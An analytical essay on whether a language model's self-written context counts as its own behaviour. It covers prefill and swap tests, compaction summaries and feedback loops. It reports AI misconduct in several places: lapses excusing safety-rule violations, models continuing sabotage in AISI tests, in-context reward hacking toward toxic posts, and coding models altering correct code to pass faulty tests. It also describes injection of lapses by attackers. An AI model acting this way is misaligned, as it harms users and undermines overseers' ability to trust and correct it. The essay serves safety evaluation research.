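Tiffany (2025), in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication*, rejects the idea that blame can pass from an earlier time to a later one. He argues that the wrong is becoming dangerously drunk, and that the injury is a consequence of that wrong. This view is easier to apply to language models because researchers can test whether early text caused later harm without deciding whether a model can deserve blame.

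The memory view has a more basic problem because it counts too much text as part of the agent. Inserted text shares the first three features in the table with the model's own text, and the model may use both in the same way. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had secretly written in his notebook, and they leave the question open. They also say that the fourth feature may not be necessary for belief. Without it, text inserted by anyone who can edit the model's context would count as the agent's own.

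### Who wrote the lapse?

A natural response is to count text as the model's own doing if the model sampled it, but not if somebody else inserted it. People make the same distinction about intoxication. Tiffany discusses Cindy Talock, who drank vodka punch at a party without knowing that it also contained a date-rape drug, and then tried to drive home when she no longer controlled what she did. Her driving may have been as bad as Dan's, but most people would judge her differently because somebody else had put her in that state.

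An invented example shows how origin affects measurement. An agent has a task with two steps. At the first step it lapses 2% of the time, perhaps by writing an excuse for ignoring a safety rule. At the second step it does harm 80% of the time if it has lapsed and 0.1% of the time if it hasn't. The total chance of harm is

$$0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.001 = 0.01698 \approx 1.7\%$$

In 10,000 runs, the agent lapses in 200 and does harm in 160 of those. It also does harm in about 10 of the other 9,800 runs. A test that starts from the beginning therefore measures a harm rate of about 1.7%, while a test that starts with the lapse already in the context measures 80%. Both figures are correct. About 94% of the harm (160 of 170 cases) follows a lapse that the agent wrote itself.

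Suppose a second agent behaves the same way at the second step but never lapses on its own. Testing from the middle still gives 80%, while testing from the beginning gives only 0.1%. Unlike the first agent, this one is dangerous mainly if an attacker or another model can put the lapse in its context.

The 94% doesn't by itself prove that the lapse caused the harm, because some tasks might be tempting enough to produce both the lapse and the harm. A researcher could test this by replacing the lapse with an innocent sentence and running the second step again. If the rate of harm fell from 80% to 0.1%, the lapse would be the cause, and preventing lapses would remove nearly all the harm. If the rate stayed at 80%, the lapse would only be a symptom. Assuming that the lapse is the cause, halving either the lapse rate or the rate of harm after a lapse would bring the total rate of harm down to about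 0.9%.

A lapse that occurs in only 2% of samples is arguably still the model's own doing. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* has a thought experiment that helps explain why. You list things you might do, with a probability for each, such as 50% for eating a pizza and 10% for going for a walk, and commit to doing whatever a random draw selects. If the draw selects the walk, it is still your walk, because you put it on the list. Similarly, the model's weights determine the probability of the lapse. Across a million runs, a 2% lapse would happen about 20,000 times, which is hard to dismiss as bad luck.

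Origin is also partly a matter of degree. A researcher might insert a sentence that the model would have written itself in one run out of 50, or one that it would write once in a billion. To turn tests from the middle into an estimate of real risk, the researcher has to weight each history $c$ by how often the model would produce it:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{harm} \mid c)$$

Starting a model from an inserted history measures only the last factor. The weights $P(c)$ have to come from runs in which the model writes its own history.

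A model responds to identical contexts in the same way, whoever wrote them. The origin of a statement does matter for what a model should infer from it, as Ortega and colleagues argued, but in tests of prefill awareness, models often couldn't tell which statements were their own. Origin is therefore more useful for estimating how often a bad history will arise, and for deciding who is to blame for it, than for predicting what the model will do next.

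### Weights or the whole trajectory

There may be no single boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto write that it can lie in different places for different purposes. In one of their exercises, a driver's actions could be presses on the accelerator, the turning force on the tires, muscle twitches or the choice of where to go. Each description is reasonable, and the right one depends on the problem.

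For a language model, one can judge the weights, and then all context is input, including what the model wrote. One can also judge the whole trajectory from the opening prompt onward, and then the model's own text is part of the behavior. In the two-step example, this gives:

| Question | What is being judged | Role of the model's own text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model respond to a given history? | The weights | Input | 80% harm after a lapse, 0.1% otherwise |
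| How often will the model do harm in use? | The whole trajectory | Part of the behavior | 1.7% harm |

The two results don't conflict. On this task, the weights determine both the 2% lapse rate and the rates of harm that follow, so they also determine the 1.7% figure. It is therefore misleading to call the weights sound and blame only the trajectory.

One could judge other units. Congdon points out that some models send each token to a different subset of their weights, and that one could even switch between two companies' models from token to token. He expects the text would still be coherent, so he prefers to treat each token as the product of the context and whichever weights were used. Beckmann and Butlin instead consider personas, the stable characters that a model can adopt. They cite work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction in a model's activations that tracks which tasks it prefers.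 In the ordinary assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, the signal was strong for phishing. If context can change what a model appears to prefer, the weights alone don't have one fixed set of preferences to judge.

People who can choose among several units may pick the one that suits them. After an incident, a developer could say that the model behaves well when it starts fresh, and a critic could cite the 80% without mentioning how rarely the lapse occurs. Choosing the unit before the test and publishing both kinds of result would prevent most of this. With those safeguards, judging by unit seems the most useful approach. It still takes origin into account, because origin determines how much a result from the middle of a task should count toward the total.

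### The swap test

A swap test measures how much the model and its context each matter. It has two halves. The researcher first holds the context fixed and changes the model, then holds the model fixed and changes the context. Suppose that agent A from the example and another agent, B, both take the second step from the same two records, with these invented rates of harm:

| | Record with a lapse | Record without a lapse |
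|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 0.1% |
| Agent B | 5% | 0.1% |

Giving the record with the lapse to B instead of A lowers the rate by 75 percentage points. Giving A the clean record lowers it by 79.9 points. Either change removes almost all the harm, so the cause would seem internal to someone who tried only the first and external to someone who tried only the second.

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Its size is the difference between what the lapse does to A and what it does to B:

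$$(80 - 0.1) - (5 - 0.1) = 75 \text{ percentage points}$$

This figure would be zero if the model and the context each added a fixed amount of harm. With an interaction this large, no single percentage describes the model's share of the harm, just as none would describe the user's share of a delusional spiral. An act can still be called "internal" if changing the weights would have prevented the harm and "external" if changing the context would have, and the same act can be both.

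A swap test gives each agent a finished record, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would have produced that record itself. If B lapses 40% of the time, its total rate of harm is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. That is worse than A's 1.7%, even though B was 16 times safer on the record with the lapse. A developer who relied on the swap test alone would choose B, the agent that causes more harm overall.

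UK AISI's sabotage tests come close to a real swap test. The four Claude models continued another model's sabotage at different rates, so the model affected the behavior. None sabotaged research unprompted, so the context also affected the behavior of the three that sometimes continued sabotage. The tests detected no effect of context on Claude Opus 4.7. But the unprompted tests were complete tasks, so they differed from the continuation tests in more than the absence of earlier sabotage.

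There are also limits to holding a context fixed across models. A new model computes different internal states from the same words, as in the rhyme that might end in "habit" instead of "rabbit". The records also diverge after the first step, because each model adds its own text. Replaying a single turn avoids this divergence but can't show where the model would have ended up.

### Users and summaries

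Many contexts mix the model's text with text written by people. Allan Brooks, for example, asked ChatGPT a question based on one of its own claims. Sorting the text by speaker would wrongly count that claim as an outside influence. A researcher could instead trace each claim to where it first appeared, but Brooks also chose which claims to repeat, and his choices shaped what ChatGPT wrote next. Such messages therefore cannot be cleanly attributed to either of them.

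Clark and Chalmers allow that one person can serve as another's memory if there is enough trust and reliance between them. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife remembered people's names for him. A user who carries a chatbot's claims from one conversation to the next does something similar for the chatbot. The chatbot may also serve as the user's memory. Brooks relied on ChatGPT so heavily that part of his belief may have rested on text it kept producing for him. This is a reason to judge the user and the model together when assessing whether a conversation is safe, since a test with a fixed list of user messages would miss how each changes the other.

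The summaries that a model writes during compaction are the closest thing it has to Otto's notebook, because it consults them at every step and usually accepts them. The model also has more control over its context while writing a summary than at any other time, since it can leave things out and reword the rest. The finished summary is fixed input like any other text, but the environment view is least convincing here because the model has just rewritten its own context.

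A summary can also obscure where its contents came from, as when Mythos 5's summary presented guesses as facts. The model could instead label each item as an observation, a user instruction or its own inference. The labels could also be wrong, but they would help the model give guesses less weight in later steps.

Compaction also affects how much of the agent continues. Moving a conversation to another server changes almost nothing inside the model, because the model processes the same transcript again. Compaction replaces that transcript with a much shorter text, so the model's internal states can change a lot even on the same server. On Beckmann and Butlin's reasoning, compaction should be a bigger break than a change of server. Chalmers's definition of a thread, as Congdon quotes it, requires the conversational history to pass to the next instance, but it is unclear from the definition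 whether a summary would be enough.

### Outputs that return through the world

A model's output can also change something outside the context and come back as new input. In 2024, Pan and colleagues showed that such loops can lead to in-context reward hacking, in which a model gets better at its objective while doing more harm. Reward hacking usually happens in training, when a model learns to exploit a flawed measure of success, but here the weights stay the same. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), Pan and colleagues' examples included models that pursued engagement on social media and became more toxic.

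*LCO* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $u$ be the user's instruction and $\tau_t$ the trajectory up to step $t$. People could score the trajectory for helpfulness, $R_h$, and for safety, $R_s$. In-context reward hacking occurs when

$$R_h(u,\tau_t) > R_h(u,\tau_1) \quad\text{but}\quad R_s(u,\tau_t) < R_s(u,\tau_1)$$

Suppose an agent posts a mild joke that gets 100 likes, then a sharper joke that gets 300, then an insult that gets 900. Unlike a chatbot that treats its own guess about a menu as evidence, this agent has correctly learned that its audience responds more to insults. Correcting its beliefs would not help, because the harm comes from pursuing likes regardless of the consequences. *LCO* therefore proposes penalizing the side effects of each action as well as rewarding progress.

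The feedback can also be false. *COBALT* (2026) tested coding models with incorrect test cases that could fail a correct program. Even the latest models at the time often changed correct code to satisfy these tests. The error came from outside the model, but whether it ended up in the code depended on the model's response.

The agent didn't write the number 900, so it is not self-generated context, but it would not have been there without the insult. The audience also decided how to respond, so *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) oversimplifies when it describes this kind of loop as agents processing their own previous outputs. Judging the whole trajectory handles the case better, provided the test includes an audience that can react. A swap test can't simply replay the recorded likes to another model, because after its first post that model would be reading responses to posts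 it never made.

Effects on the world can also act as memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) presents evidence from reinforcement learning that agents can use traces in their environment in place of some of their own memory. A language model's context may therefore hold only part of what it has recorded. If a developer clears the context of an agent that has created fake accounts and posted messages, the accounts and messages remain, and a fresh copy can find them. This happened in AISI's cybersecurity tests, where later agents used accounts left by an earlier one. To give an agent a clean start after a lapse, a developer would have to undo its changes to the world as well as clear its context.
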